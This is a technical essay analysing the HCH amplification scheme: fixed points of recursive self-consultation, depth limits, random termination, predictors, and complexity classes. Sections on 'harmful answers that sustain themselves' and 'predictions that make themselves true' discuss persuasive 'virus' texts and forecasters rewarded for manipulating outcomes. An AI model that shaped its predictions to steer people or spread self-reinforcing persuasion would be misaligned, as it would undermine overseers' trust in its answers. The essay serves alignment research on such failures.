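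Randomness breaks the argument, because there are infinitely many tables of probabilities. The vote among three copies gets closer and closer to 0 or 1 without ever repeating a value. Other sequences don't settle at all. Suppose someone asks Hugh, "Do copies of you disagree about this question?" He asks the machine the same thing ten times and hears "yes" k times. He then writes "yes" with probability k(10 − k)/25, which is 1 if the replies are evenly split and 0 if they are unanimous. The average value of k(10 − k) is 90p(1 − p), so

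p_(n+1) = 3.6p_n(1 − p_n)

This is a logistic map, a standard example in the study of chaos. Starting from 0.5, it gives 0.9, 0.324, 0.788, 0.600, 0.864 and 0.424, and longer calculations show no repeating pattern. There are two fixed points, 0 and 13/18, but a sequence that starts near either one moves away from it. A tiny difference in the bottom answers eventually changes p_n by a large amount, so estimating HCH_1000's answer requires knowing almost exactly how the lowest Hughs behave.

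### Mixing earlier levels

Training each new level on a random mix of earlier levels might remedy the flipping. In the simplest version, each of Hugh's calls is equally likely to go to any earlier level, so p_(n+1) depends on the average of p_0 to p_n instead of on p_n alone.

This works for the contradicting Hugh. If p_0 is 1, then p_1 is 0, and their average is 1/2. A Hugh who contradicts this mix says "yes" half the time, which keeps the average at 1/2, so Hugh does the same at every later level. Any other p_0 gives the same result, because p_0 and 1 − p_0 always average 1/2.

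Mixing also stops the vaccine and drug answers from changing places, but their common value still depends on Hugh's answers at the bottom level. If Hugh alone would say "yes" to one and "no" to the other, both settle at 1/2. If he would say "yes" to both, both stay at "yes". Mixing affects the vote even less. Starting from 0.6, the next three levels give 0.648, 0.682 and 0.709, so the sequence still approaches 1, but more slowly than before. Starting from 0.4, it still goes to 0.

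Mixing earlier levels cannot reduce the number of solutions. If every earlier level answers exactly as some fixed point J does, then any mix of them does too, and the next level is J again. Mixing can, however, change which fixed point a sequence approaches, or whether it approaches one at all.

Mixing during training also differs from averaging the answers of finished trees. The Hugh who asks his own question twice and writes "yes" unless both replies are "yes" has a fixed point where the probability of "yes" is about 0.62. If he says "yes" when he works alone, the ordinary cut-off trees alternate between "yes" and "no", so their answers average 1/2. But 1/2 isn't consistent, because a Hugh who consulted a machine that says "yes" half the time would say "yes" three quarters of the time. If each level instead consults an equal mix of all the earlier ones, the probabilities of "yes" are 1,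 0, 0.75, 0.66, 0.64 and so on, approaching 0.62.

If Hugh makes at most one call per question, averaging finished trees is enough, because consulting an average of several question-answerers gives the average of the results of consulting each one. Applying F to the average of HCH_0 to HCH_n therefore gives the average of HCH_1 to HCH_(n+1). These two averages differ only in the terms HCH_0 and HCH_(n+1), each divided by n + 1, so the difference shrinks to zero as n grows.

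With more calls there is no such guarantee, and mixing during training may also fail. In a similar procedure from game theory, called fictitious play, each player responds to the average of the other's past moves. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that these averages can cycle forever in a game with three moves per player. A Hugh who sampled the machine often enough could imitate such players closely, so mixing probably can't guarantee a limit for every Hugh.

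### Which combinations are possible

If the tree ends, the agreement theorem gives a single answer, which is also the limit of the depth-bounded answers as the depth increases.

If HCH_n approaches a limit J for every question, then J is a fixed point of F. F is continuous, so F(HCH_n) approaches F(J). F(HCH_n) is also HCH_(n+1), which approaches J, so F(J) = J.

If the limit is the same whatever the bottom answers are, there is only one fixed point. Any fixed point can supply the bottom answers, and every level above then reproduces it, so it must equal the limit. The converse doesn't hold, since the contradicting Hugh has only one fixed point and usually no limit.

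In the table, "one" and "many" refer to randomised fixed points, which include deterministic ones. The last row has to allow whole numbers of any size as answers, because a randomised fixed point always exists when there are finitely many possible answers and a limit on calls.

| Question | Does the tree end? | Fixed points | Depth limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long is the flight? | Yes | One | Exists, whatever the bottom answers |
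| Which of 2, 3 and 4 divides 15? (keeping or replacing the machine's reply) | No | One | Exists, whatever the bottom answers |
| What is the opposite of your answer to this question? | No | One, and it is random | Exists only if the bottom answer is "yes" half the time |
| Is the poem good? (majority of three replies) | No | Three | Always exists, but depends on the bottom answers |
| Do vaccines, or drugs, deserve more money? (each copies the other) | No | Infinitely many | Exists only if the two bottom answers have the same odds |
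| What number is one larger than the answer to this question? | No | None | Doesn't exist, because the answer grows by 1 at every level |

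## Harmful answers that sustain themselves

A consistent set of answers can be useless or harmful. Suppose Hugh gives up easily. When he asks the machine about a hard question and it replies "I don't know", he writes "I don't know" as well. A machine that gives this answer to every hard question is consistent, although Hugh might have answered many of them if he had received better replies.

*An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* describes the general difficulty and gives some of Christiano's designs as examples. Someone seeking a reflective equilibrium in his moral views stops when he no longer wants to change them. Only those views determine when he stops, so a mistake in the setup can make him stop in the wrong place. Likewise, J satisfies the equation J = F(J) if it matches what Hugh writes after consulting J, whether or not what he writes is true.

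### The virus and the universal answer

*Implementing our considered judgment* gives an extreme case. Suppose reading a text V leads Hugh to answer V, whatever the question. If J answers every question with V, then a Hugh who consults J does too, so J is a fixed point. Christiano calls V a virus, and in a comment on his post, cousin_it describes it as a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever uses the machine.

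Cousin_it adds that, even without brainwashing, HCH might be irrationally convinced that God exists but that nobody can communicate the proof. This only requires Hugh to trust his copies. He asks whether God exists and hears "yes", then asks for the proof and hears that it can't be put into words. He reports both answers because a copy of himself who spent days on the question presumably had his reasons. Every copy reasons this way, even though none of them has seen a proof.

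Write J_V for the machine that always replies V. The virus is a fixed point exactly when

H(q, J_V) = V for every question q.

So Hugh must consult the machine about every question he wouldn't have answered with V anyway, and its replies must override everything else he does in his few days. V only has to persuade a Hugh who gets no sensible replies, because J_V never gives any.

Christiano isn't sure that any text has this property, and he points out that he can answer some questions directly. One such question is enough to rule out the total virus. If Hugh answers "What is 2 + 2?" without using the machine, every fixed point gives 4 for that question.

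A partial virus is harder to exclude. Suppose J answers V to every question in some set S and answers all others sensibly. This is consistent if Hugh still writes V for every question in S when some of the replies he gets are sensible, and still answers sensibly outside S when some of the replies are V. S could be as small as the two malaria questions that defer to each other. By the agreement theorem, Hugh's direct answers prevent V from displacing the proper answer to any well-founded question, meaning one whose tree ends, but they may not exclude V from other questions.

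Christiano also warns that harmful effects could spread among related questions without perfect copying. Suppose that for each question in S, Hugh asks three others in S, and each V he receives has an independent 50% chance of making him write V. If p is the probability of V, consistency requires

p = 1 − (1 − p/2)³

The solutions are p = 0 and p = 3 − √5, or about 0.76. With a 30% chance instead of 50%, only p = 0 remains. The virus can sustain itself if each V leads to more than one new V on average. V appears in a cut-off tree only if some of the lowest Hughs write it. If one in a million of them does, HCH_40 returns V about 74% of the time.

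### Why nobody has to design the virus

Asking the same question again finds the best plan for getting to the moon, but it can find V just as well. Suppose Hugh always asks the machine his own question, always writes V after reading V, and otherwise writes V with a probability of one in a million. HCH_1000 then returns V only about 0.1% of the time, but the only fixed point returns it every time. Requiring consistency selects whatever answer Hugh keeps once he has seen it, whether it is a correct answer he recognises or a wrong one he can't resist.

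This helps to explain why Christiano would focus on well-founded questions if scrutiny can't catch the harmful answers. He wants to avoid "the implicit optimization power of a fixed point computation". Hugh could then no longer re-ask his own question.

Well-founded questions remove the search hidden in the fixed point, but Hugh could still deliberately search for something dangerous. Suppose he searches all possible one-page proposals by repeated halving, as with the list of holiday destinations. This tree ends, so the result is unique, but the winner may simply be the most persuasive page anyone could write.

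### Can Hugh be careful enough?

Christiano's main hope is that Hugh can examine his own reasoning in extreme detail. Before each step, Hugh can write down what he is about to do and ask whether it might introduce an error. He can repeat checks in different ways, split the work into smaller pieces, and ask whether reading an answer would lead him into a mistake. Christiano expects some level of scrutiny to catch every plausible failure of this kind.

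But the machine also answers the questions about safety. If Hugh asks whether a text is safe to read, a bad fixed point may include a false "yes", because the copy who judges the text must read it and can be misled by it. Hugh could instead give each sentence to a different copy, so that nobody sees enough to be misled, and have each copy judge his sentence directly. These checks are well-founded, so a bad fixed point can't change their results. They may still be wrong, since a misleading argument can consist of sentences that each look harmless alone.

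Christiano compares the problem to computing in the presence of errors, where a correcting step helps only if it removes more errors than it introduces. His intuition is that a careful Hugh would come out ahead. To put numbers on this, suppose Hugh asks a yes-or-no question three times and takes the majority, as with the poem, but then writes down the opposite by mistake with probability e. If p_n is the probability of a wrong answer at depth n,

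p_(n+1) = e + (1 − 2e)(3p_n² − 2p_n³)

With e at 1%, the error rate settles at about 1.03%, provided the lowest Hughs are wrong less than half the time. With e at 20%, it drifts to 50%, which is no better than chance. The threshold between these two outcomes is e = 1/6.

The vote preserves a wrong answer just as well as a right one. If the lowest Hughs are wrong more than half the time and e is 1%, the error rate settles near 99%. The formula assumes the three replies are independent, but an argument that exploits a weakness in Hugh's thinking is likely to fool all three copies. Checking in a different way is therefore more useful than repeating the same check.

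Rules set in advance could help too. Hugh might refuse to search through all possible texts, or decline political questions because people reason badly about them. But if he declines political questions, he can't help with moral and social problems that are also political. Rules about his own searches also don't protect him from an outsider who uses a computer to find a harmful question that looks innocent and asks it of the Hugh at the top.

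Christiano's later reply to cousin_it, that ruling out a bad solution takes work, is more cautious than the essay.

### Predictions that make themselves true

Having several solutions matters more when a trained model replaces the perfect imitation, because the model's predictions of Hugh's answers are also the replies he reads. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasts that influence what they predict. In one example, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a bank run, and readers then decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each turn out to be accurate. Under the quadratic scoring rule, which normally rewards honest probabilities, their expected scores are 0.82, 0.52 and 0.82. A forecaster choosing among them to maximize its score would avoid 60% but have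 no reason to prefer 10% to 90%. (A forecast that isn't quite accurate can score even higher.) V is an excellent prediction by this standard because it makes Hugh completely predictable.

The training method determines whether a model gains from this influence. Oesterheld and colleagues show that some methods lead to fixed points because they fit each forecast to the outcome without rewarding the forecaster for changing the outcome. The starting forecast then affects which fixed point is reached. In the bank example, repeated refitting leads to 90% from any forecast above 60%, and to 10% from any forecast below. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that training on data unaffected by a model's own predictions gives the model no incentive to account for their influence, though it might still generalise by looking for self-consistent predictions. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative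 Binary Prediction*, constructs scoring rules that avoid rewarding manipulation in a simple model with two outcomes. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) warns that changing the learning algorithm can expose an incentive that had no effect before. Its remedy worked in small test environments but did not work well in content recommendation experiments.

### Habits that reproduce themselves

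Finite trees have a related problem, called attractors. An attractor is a set of messages such that a Hugh who receives one is likely to write another, though not necessarily an identical one. For example, if a very sad question makes Hugh ask sad sub-questions, the sadness passes down the tree until some copy answers without asking anything. That copy's reply might also be sad, and so might the replies of the copies above it.

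Suppose a city asks Hugh whether it can afford a tram. He asks his copies about the costs of track, vehicles and staff, and they ask about the costs of steel, land and pensions. After five levels, everyone is looking up prices and nobody has asked who would ride the tram. The tree ends there, so its answer is unique. If the city had asked how a tram would change people's journeys, the answer might have been the opposite. A lower depth limit wouldn't help, because at depth 2 the lowest copies would still be working on costs but would have to guess them.

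As answers pass up the tree, no small set of them can reproduce itself regardless of the question, because Hugh will answer 56 when asked for 7 × 8, however gloomy the replies he receives. Attractors of this kind therefore persist only with some probability. A pattern that survives each level with probability 90% has a 35% chance of surviving ten levels. A pattern can last indefinitely if its chance of disappearing falls quickly enough from level to level. If the chances at successive levels are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it survives any finite number of levels with a probability above one half.

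To last, a pattern must also correct itself, so that a slightly altered message leads back to the usual kind. A precise sequence of flashing lights that hypnotised people into passing it on would be a poor attractor, since one mistake could break it. If Hugh retypes a 1,000-character text with an error rate of one character in a thousand, it has less than a 1% chance of surviving five copies unchanged. Such errors offer less protection against a virus that he passes on whole by copying the file. A mood or a way of framing a problem survives rewording. Likely attractors therefore look like exaggerated versions of ordinary human habits: a familiar framing, a tone, an apparent solution to everything that seems too important not to pass on, or a conspiracy theory.

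Most self-sustaining answers are harmless in themselves, but they persist because of how people react to them, which has little to do with whether they are true. Hugh may know this and ask his copies for arguments that could change his mind, but such a search also favours whatever people find hard to resist.

Human researchers face the same danger, since they build on their own earlier thoughts and on what others have written. If a reliable imitation of them would get stuck in some strange pattern, perhaps they would as well. But HCH differs from a research community in ways that could make its attractors stronger. All its members have the same mind, so an idea that appeals to one appeals to all, and no one has a different temperament that would lead them to dismiss it. They also communicate only through short written messages, whereas a human researcher retains nearly everything he knew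 the day before.

Replacing Hugh with a group of people who discuss each question on a forum would make the minds less alike. Longer sessions would ease the other problem, because a copy with two weeks could spend the first week learning what earlier copies had found and the second adding to it. He would still miss whatever they had noticed but not written down.

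## Ending the tree by random direct answers

Even if Hugh's questions never get easier, an outside rule can end the tree. Whenever someone consults the machine, it answers directly, without further consultation, with probability ε. Otherwise a copy of Hugh gets the question and can consult the machine up to b times under the same rule. The Hugh at the top always works on his question himself. Nobody has to choose a maximum depth, and the copies don't need to know their level.

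The mathematics here is standard, but the calculations for HCH don't come from published work on HCH.

### The branching threshold

Suppose Hugh always makes exactly b calls. Each call reaches another copy with probability 1 − ε, so on average he puts

m = (1 − ε)b

further copies to work. (If he sometimes makes fewer calls, m is an upper limit.) This is a branching process, a model that Francis Galton and Henry Watson introduced in the 19th century to study how populations grow or die out. Roch (2023), in *Branching processes*, a textbook chapter, proves that the average size of generation n is m^n. The average number of Hughs in the whole tree is therefore 1 + m + m² + …, which equals 1/(1 − m) if m is below 1.

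| m | Probability that the tree ends | Average number of Hughs |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 1 | 1/(1 − m) |
| Exactly 1, with b at least 2 | 1 | Infinite |
| Above 1 | Less than 1 | Infinite |

In the middle row, nearly all trees die out early, but a few grow so large that every level still contains one Hugh on average. With b = 1, m is 1 only if ε is 0, and then the chain of copies never ends.

For an example above the threshold, take b = 2 and ε = 0.4, so that m is 1.2. Let x be the probability that a call ever gets a reply. It gets a direct answer with probability 0.4, and otherwise it goes to a copy whose own two calls must both get replies:

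x = 0.4 + 0.6x²

The solutions are 2/3 and 1. To find out which is correct, we calculate the probability that a reply arrives from a tree with at most n levels. This probability starts at 0.4, rises to 0.496, 0.548 and 0.580 as n increases, and approaches 2/3 without ever passing it. So a call gets a reply with probability 2/3, and the Hugh at the top, who needs two replies, finishes with probability 4/9.

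Etessami and Yannakakis prove in *Recursive Markov Chains, Stochastic Grammars, and Monotone Systems of Nonlinear Equations* that the smallest solution is always the right one for a recursive Markov chain, which is a set of random processes that can call one another as a program calls its subroutines. HCH fits this description if there are finitely many questions and answers, with one process for each question and one exit for each answer. The larger solution, 1, describes a machine that always replies, which is consistent with the rule but is not what the tree produces.

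The programmer orlp came across the same ambiguity in a program where each call stops with probability 1/2 and otherwise calls the program again between one and five times. The equation for the chance that the whole program eventually stops has two solutions, 1 and roughly 0.684. Each call makes 1.5 further calls on average, which is more than one, so the smaller solution is correct, even though intuitively the program should always stop eventually.

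Exactly at the threshold, the tree ends with probability 1 but may take a long time. With b = 2 and ε = 1/2, a call leads to at least ten levels of Hughs with probability 14%, at least 100 with probability 1.9%, and at least 1,000 with probability 0.2%. Etessami and Yannakakis use this case to show how slowly the calculation can converge.

Hugh may also make more calls for some questions than for others. Suppose a broad question leads him to ask one broad and four narrow questions, while a narrow question leads to one of each. If a level has one broad question for every two narrow ones, the next level has three broad questions for every six narrow ones. The tree settles into this ratio, with the number of questions tripling at each level, so ε must be at least 2/3 for the tree to end with certainty. Assuming that every question leads to five calls would overstate this threshold as 4/5.

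This calculation assumes that the replies don't affect what Hugh asks next. *Polynomial Time Algorithms for Multi-Type Branching Processes and Stochastic Context-Free Grammars* (Etessami, Stewart and Yannakakis, 2012) gives an efficient way to approximate the ending probabilities in that case. If later questions do depend on earlier replies, the general theory of recursive Markov chains applies, and even deciding whether a process ends with probability 1 can be much harder. The condition (1 − ε)b < 1 avoids this difficulty because it works whatever Hugh asks, if he never makes more than b calls.

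### Why the trees are usually small

m is below 1 only if, on average, fewer than one of Hugh's calls reaches another copy, however many calls he makes. If he asks ten questions, more than nine must get direct answers on average.

With b = 10 and ε = 0.91, m is 0.9 and the tree contains ten Hughs on average. They make 100 calls, of which 91 get direct answers. The ten-level tree that cousin_it described to Christiano, also with ten questions per person, has more than a billion Hughs. The average of ten is misleading because a few large trees account for most of it. With probability 39%, all ten of the top Hugh's calls get direct answers and he is the only one who can consult anybody. With probability 15% there are exactly two Hughs, so more than half of trees contain one or two.

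Lowering ε towards 0.9 raises the average number of Hughs in a tree, but most trees stay small. At ε = 0.9000001, trees contain a million Hughs on average. The top Hugh still gets only direct answers 35% of the time, and more than half of the trees contain at most three Hughs. If ε falls below 0.9, some trees never end.

Going above the threshold doesn't produce large finite trees either. In the example with b = 2 and ε = 0.4, a call eventually gets a reply with probability 2/3 and is answered directly with probability 0.4, so 60% of the calls that get a reply are answered directly. These replied-to calls behave like calls under a rule with ε = 0.6, and each involves two Hughs on average. A random rule cautious enough to end the tree usually leaves a small one, and a less cautious rule adds a chance that the tree never ends.

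### One solution and an error bound

If m is below 1, the altered system also has exactly one consistent set of answers. Let D(q) be the distribution of direct answers to question q. The consultation map becomes

F_ε(J)(q) = εD(q) + (1 − ε)H(q, J)

where H(q, J) is now the distribution of Hugh's answers. To compare two question-answerers J and K, let d(J, K) be the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of answers to any one question.

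Now give two Hughs the same question and the same coin tosses, but let one consult J and the other K. For each call, we can draw the two replies together so that they differ with probability at most d(J, K), while each still has its correct distribution. As long as the replies match, both Hughs ask the same questions. They make at most b calls, so the probability that any of their replies differ is at most b × d(J, K), and their final answers can differ only in that case. Direct answers are the same for both, which leaves

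d(F_ε(J), F_ε(K)) ≤ (1 − ε)b × d(J, K) = m × d(J, K)

A map is a contraction if it multiplies every distance by at most some fixed number below 1. If J and K are fixed points of F_ε, the inequality above becomes d(J, K) ≤ m × d(J, K), so the distance between them is 0 and they are equal. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, even when there are infinitely many possible answers.

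The answers at the bottom therefore also soon stop mattering. If we cut the machine's tree off after n levels, each level multiplies the error by at most m, so the error is at most m^n. With b = 10 and ε = 0.91, a depth of 44 is enough to get within 1%. The general error bound for random trees gives the same figure, because the probability that at least one call reaches level n is at most the average number of calls that do, which is m^n.

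*Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (Yannakakis, 2008) describes an older use of this argument. In the stochastic games that Lloyd Shapley introduced, two players move between states, and the game stops with probability at least q after each move. The equation for the values of the states is a contraction with factor 1 − q, so it has one solution. In an equivalent version, the game never stops but later rewards count for less. Any q above 0 is enough because a game follows a single path, but Hugh's calls branch, so ε must exceed 1 − 1/b.

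### Who gives the direct answer?

Suppose direct answers come from Hugh working alone. The equation is then

J = ε × HCH_0 + (1 − ε) × F(J)

which isn't the equation for HCH. It may have a unique solution, but that solution belongs to a different system. For example, Hugh finds twice 351 × 5019 by asking for the product and doubling the reply. A copy who gets the product question makes three easy calls, so b is 3 and ε must be above 2/3 to guarantee an end for all of Hugh's possible questions. With ε = 0.7, the product question gets a direct answer 70% of the time. This answer is the rounded 1,750,000, and the final result is 3,500,000. Only 30% of the time does he get the exact result, which HCH without the random rule gives every time. The tree for this question ends by itself, so the rule makes the answer worse and solves no problem.

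Alternatively, direct answers could come from a predictor that knows exactly what Hugh would write with J's help. Then D is F(J), and

J = ε × F(J) + (1 − ε) × F(J) = F(J)

The equation no longer contains the probability ε, and it has exactly the same solutions as the original, including the virus V if V was one. The contraction proof does not apply here, because it assumed that the direct answers stay the same when J changes.

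A predictor with fixed answers P gives an intermediate case, J = εP + (1 − ε)F(J). If m is below 1, this equation has one solution. If P is also a fixed point of F, that solution is P, because J = P satisfies the equation. So if such a predictor answers V everywhere, V is the system's only consistent answer because whoever chose the predictor chose V.

### What happens as ε approaches zero

When the direct answers come from Hugh alone, a small ε changes the original equation very little, so we might be able to define HCH as the limit of the altered systems as ε goes to zero. This works for several of the questions that caused trouble for cut-off trees. In the table, p₀ is the probability that Hugh answers "yes" when working alone. For the malaria questions, Hugh working alone says "yes" to vaccines and "no" to drugs.

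| What Hugh does | Solution for ε above 0 | As ε approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the reply to his own question | "Yes" with probability p₀ | p₀ |
| Contradicts the reply to his own question | "Yes" with probability (1 − ε + εp₀)/(2 − ε) | 1/2 |
| Copies between vaccines and drugs | "Yes" with probability 1/(2 − ε) for vaccines and (1 − ε)/(2 − ε) for drugs | 1/2 for both |
| Adds 1 to the reply, or writes 0 if alone | n with probability ε(1 − ε)^n | No limit |

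The copying Hugh keeps his unaided answer at every ε. The contradicting Hugh approaches his only fixed point instead of alternating between "yes" and "no". The last row is the question about the number one larger than its own answer. It has no randomised fixed point when every whole number is a possible answer. Random endings give it one, but as ε shrinks, the probability of each number falls to 0, so the limit is not a probability distribution.

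In all four rows Hugh makes one call, so m = 1 − ε is below 1 for every ε above 0. If he makes at most one call per question and there are finitely many questions and answers, the limit as ε goes to 0 always exists. This limit is a fixed point of F, because the altered solution J differs from F(J) by at most ε. If he makes b ≥ 2 calls, a single solution is guaranteed only for ε above 1 − 1/b, so the guarantee doesn't cover small ε.

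The vote on the poem shows what can happen below that point. Hugh asks three copies and follows the majority. Suppose that on his own he likes the poem half the time. Then

p = ε/2 + (1 − ε)(3p² − 2p³)

Writing p as 1/2 + x turns this into

x = (1 − ε)(3x/2 − 2x³)

One solution is x = 0, so p = 1/2. Any others must satisfy 2x² = 3/2 − 1/(1 − ε), which has non-zero solutions only if ε is below 1/3. At ε = 0.2 the three values of p are 0.15, 0.5 and 0.85, and at ε = 0.1 they are 0.06, 0.5 and 0.94. As ε approaches 0, they tend to 0, 1/2 and 1, the solutions of the original vote.

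Since b is 3, the contraction proof guarantees a unique solution only when ε is above 2/3. The solution is still unique when ε is between 1/3 and 2/3, although the tree may never end. So a contraction is sufficient for a unique solution but not necessary.

Random endings also weaken anything that depends on long chains of calls. Suppose Hugh asks the machine his own question, always repeats V after reading it, and otherwise writes V once in a million times. Without random endings, the only fixed point always returns V. With ε = 1%, the chain contains about 100 Hughs, and V appears about once in 10,000 answers. Random endings weaken useful searches in the same way. If Hugh finds the best plan for getting to the moon once in a thousand attempts and recognises it when he sees it, the probability of returning that plan at the fixed point drops from 100% to about 9%.

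### Consulting a human 1% of the time

In Christiano's scheme for approximating considered judgment, a predictor directly answers every incoming question, and 1% of the time a human works to keep the predictor accurate. *Implementing our considered judgment* first describes the human as helping with the incoming question, but in the detailed procedure he works on a separate training question.

The predictor works from a log L of questions, each followed by its answer. Predict(L) is a random draw from the predictor's forecast of the next entry. To get J's answer to a question Q, we imagine adding Q to the log and predict what comes next:

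J(Q) = Predict(L + Q)

When a question Q₀ arrives, J answers it with a single prediction. In 99% of cases nothing else happens. In the other 1%, the first version of the scheme goes through these steps:

1. J answers Q₀ as usual.
2. The system generates a random training question Q.
3. The human spends a few days answering Q. He may consult J as often as he likes, and the log stays unchanged while he works.
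4. The system adds Q and his answer to the log.

No run produces an endless tree, because each time the human consults J, he gets one prediction, with no further coin tosses or humans involved. Each incoming question therefore needs at most one human, and on average one question in a hundred needs one.

If calls in Christiano's scheme also had a 1% chance of reaching another human, the branching threshold would apply. If each human made 50 calls, m would be 0.5 and the tree would end. But Christiano lets the human write programs that call J, and a program could easily make thousands of calls. With 1,000 calls, m would be 10.

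With a perfect predictor, the scheme satisfies J = F(J), so consulting a human 1% of the time doesn't remove any of the original solutions. If the human keeps writing V after reading V, the logged answers will match those of a predictor that answers V.

A predictor can make very few errors and still be far from an exact solution. Yannakakis distinguishes a point that nearly satisfies x = F(x) from a point near an actual solution. The Hugh who spontaneously writes V once in a million times is an example. A predictor that never answers V is wrong about him only once in a million times, yet the only exact solution answers V every time. The error is welcome here, but if V were the best plan for getting to the moon, this nearly perfect predictor would never give it.

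The rate can be much lower than 1%. In *human in the counterfactual loop*, a related proposal for supervising autonomous systems, Christiano suggests a probability of around 0.001%, so a million decisions would need about ten consultations instead of ten thousand. The system predicts what the human would say if he were randomly selected, and it acts on this prediction whether or not he is later asked, so his actual answer can arrive long after the decision. The probability stays above zero because the predictor may need examples, and because a human who steps in once a century may have forgotten what he is supposed to do.

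### Getting sensible training questions

Random files are nearly always meaningless, so the first version doesn't prepare the predictor for real questions. Also, if 100,000 coin tosses spell out a sensible question about scientific method, the human may reasonably conclude that something is wrong with the coins. He might then answer differently than he would if somebody had asked him the question, and such an event is too rare to test.

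To let the predictor generate realistic training questions instead, Christiano adds markers to the log. A 0 means that a question and its answer follow, and a 1 means that a question follows without an answer. J(Q) becomes Predict(L + [0] + Q), and the procedure for the 1% of cases changes:

1. J answers Q₀ as before.
2. The predictor generates a training question Q by predicting what would follow a 1.
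3. The human answers Q, and J answers each of his sub-questions with a single prediction.
4. The system picks a random question Q* from those J answered in steps 1 and 3. With probability 1/2 it adds 0, Q and the human's answer to the log. Otherwise it adds 1 and Q*.

Suppose someone asks how long a flight will take, and J replies "8 hours". The predictor then generates the question "Is there a headwind?" Hugh reads the forecast and writes "yes" without consulting J. The flight question is the only one J has answered, so it must be Q*. The log gains either the headwind question with the answer "yes", which trains the predictor on how Hugh answers, or the flight question on its own, which trains it on what people ask.

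If the predictions are good, Q has the same distribution as Q*, so J trains on the kinds of questions it has to answer. These include Hugh's sub-questions, which may look quite different from the questions from outside.

The training questions are now circular too, since they should resemble the sub-questions Hugh asks while answering training questions. Suppose J stays fixed, Hugh always asks ten sub-questions, and Q* is equally likely to be any of the eleven questions J answered. Then Q* comes from outside with probability 1/11. Otherwise it is a sub-question of a training question, which came from outside with probability 1/11, and so on. A training question is therefore k steps below an outside question with probability (1/11)(10/11)^k, and is ten steps below on average. This is a chain with one call at each step and ε = 1/11, so the contraction proof gives exactly one consistent mix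 of questions, though the answers may still have several solutions.

Christiano's Arbital essay *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a simpler way to match training to use. The system first answers a real question, then a random draw determines whether a human will answer it too. If the learner can't predict the draw, there can be no noticeable difference between the questions it trains on and the questions it has to answer. Christiano considers this close to ordinary supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples labelled by people. A later post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, identifies this method with the counterfactual oracles proposal.

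For HCH, the draws would have to include the questions that Hugh asks J while answering a selected question. The branching threshold then applies to the human workload. With a 1% chance of selection and 50 sub-questions each time, every selected question leads on average to two sessions of human work in total. With 200 sub-questions, m is 2 and the backlog may grow forever. Even then, no Hugh has to wait, because J has already answered each question before it is selected.

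### Drawing one random depth for the whole tree

Tossing a separate coin for every call ends different branches at different depths. We could instead draw a single random number N before anyone starts and use HCH_N. Every N is finite, so the tree always ends, whatever b is. The answer has exactly one distribution: the average of the distributions of HCH_0, HCH_1, HCH_2 and so on, weighted by the probability of each depth.

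To compare the two rules, let N equal n with probability ε(1 − ε)^n, and let Hugh alone give the direct answers when there are separate coins. Count everyone who works on one call, including those who answer directly. Under either rule, the average number of people at level n is m^n, so the average total is 1/(1 − m) if m is below 1 and infinite otherwise. A random depth at the root always gives a finite tree, but the average tree is no smaller than with separate coins.

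The trees have very different shapes. With b = 10 and ε = 0.91, a tree with separate coins reaches the third level with probability 3.9%, and when it does, that level has about 19 people on average. With one depth for the whole tree, the probability is only 0.07%, but then all 1,000 places at that level are full.

If Hugh makes exactly one call, the two rules give the same answers, because there is only one branch to end. With more calls they can differ. Suppose Hugh asks his own question twice and writes "yes" unless both replies are "yes", and that he says "yes" when he works alone. With one random depth for the whole tree, both replies come from trees of the same depth, so they are always identical. At ε = 0.6, the probability of "yes" is 0.77 with separate coins and 0.71 with one random depth. As ε approaches 0, the probability with separate coins approaches his fixed point of about 0.62,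 while the probability with one random depth approaches 0.5, the average of his finished trees.

Drawing the depth N at the root does allow any distribution, so the tree needn't be small. If N is 9 or 10 with equal probability, every Hugh above the bottom level gets answers to his sub-questions, and the tree never has more than ten levels of sub-questions. The contradicting Hugh then answers "yes" exactly half the time, whatever he would say alone.

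## What a depth limit costs in computing power

A strategy that needs eleven levels of sub-questions fails in a tree that stops after ten. This matters only if Hugh has no shallower way to reach the answer. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them, can partly determine when no shallower way exists.

P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. PSPACE contains those it can solve with polynomial memory and no time limit. EXP contains those it can solve in exponential time, such as 2^n or 2^(n²) steps. PSPACE contains P, and EXP contains PSPACE.

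To apply these classes to HCH, we model Hugh as a polynomial-time procedure. He can follow any instructions that take polynomial time, including writing questions and reading replies, and the machine still answers at once. *AI safety via debate* used this kind of model for debate, and Hubinger extended it to HCH in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020).

Assume that Hugh is deterministic and that no message is longer than some fixed polynomial in the length of the original question. The depth limit then determines what HCH can solve:

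| Depth limit for a question of length n | Problems HCH can solve |
|---|---|
| Constant | P |
| Polynomial in n | PSPACE |
| None, as long as the tree ends | EXP |

### Constant, polynomial and unlimited depth

Hugh alone can solve every problem in P. If each Hugh makes at most n² calls, the bottom level of HCH_3 has at most n^6 copies of Hugh. Each copy works for polynomial time, so an ordinary computer can do all their work in polynomial time too. The same argument works for any fixed depth, so even HCH_1000 solves nothing outside P, although the polynomial is enormous.

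With polynomial depth, Hugh can evaluate statements such as "For every x there is a y such that exactly one of x and y is true". He asks one copy about the case where x is true and another about the case where x is false, and answers "yes" if both say "yes". Each copy asks two more copies, one for each value of y, and answers "yes" if at least one of them does. The statement is true because y can always be the opposite of x. A statement with 100 variables takes depth 100 and up to 2^100 humans at the bottom.

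Problems of this kind are PSPACE-complete, so a computer can translate any PSPACE problem into one of them in polynomial time. The top Hugh can translate his question first and then work through the variables. Conversely, a computer can follow the tree one branch at a time and store only the notes of the humans on the current path. That path has polynomially many humans with polynomially long notes, so storing them takes only polynomial memory. HCH with polynomial depth therefore solves exactly the problems in PSPACE.

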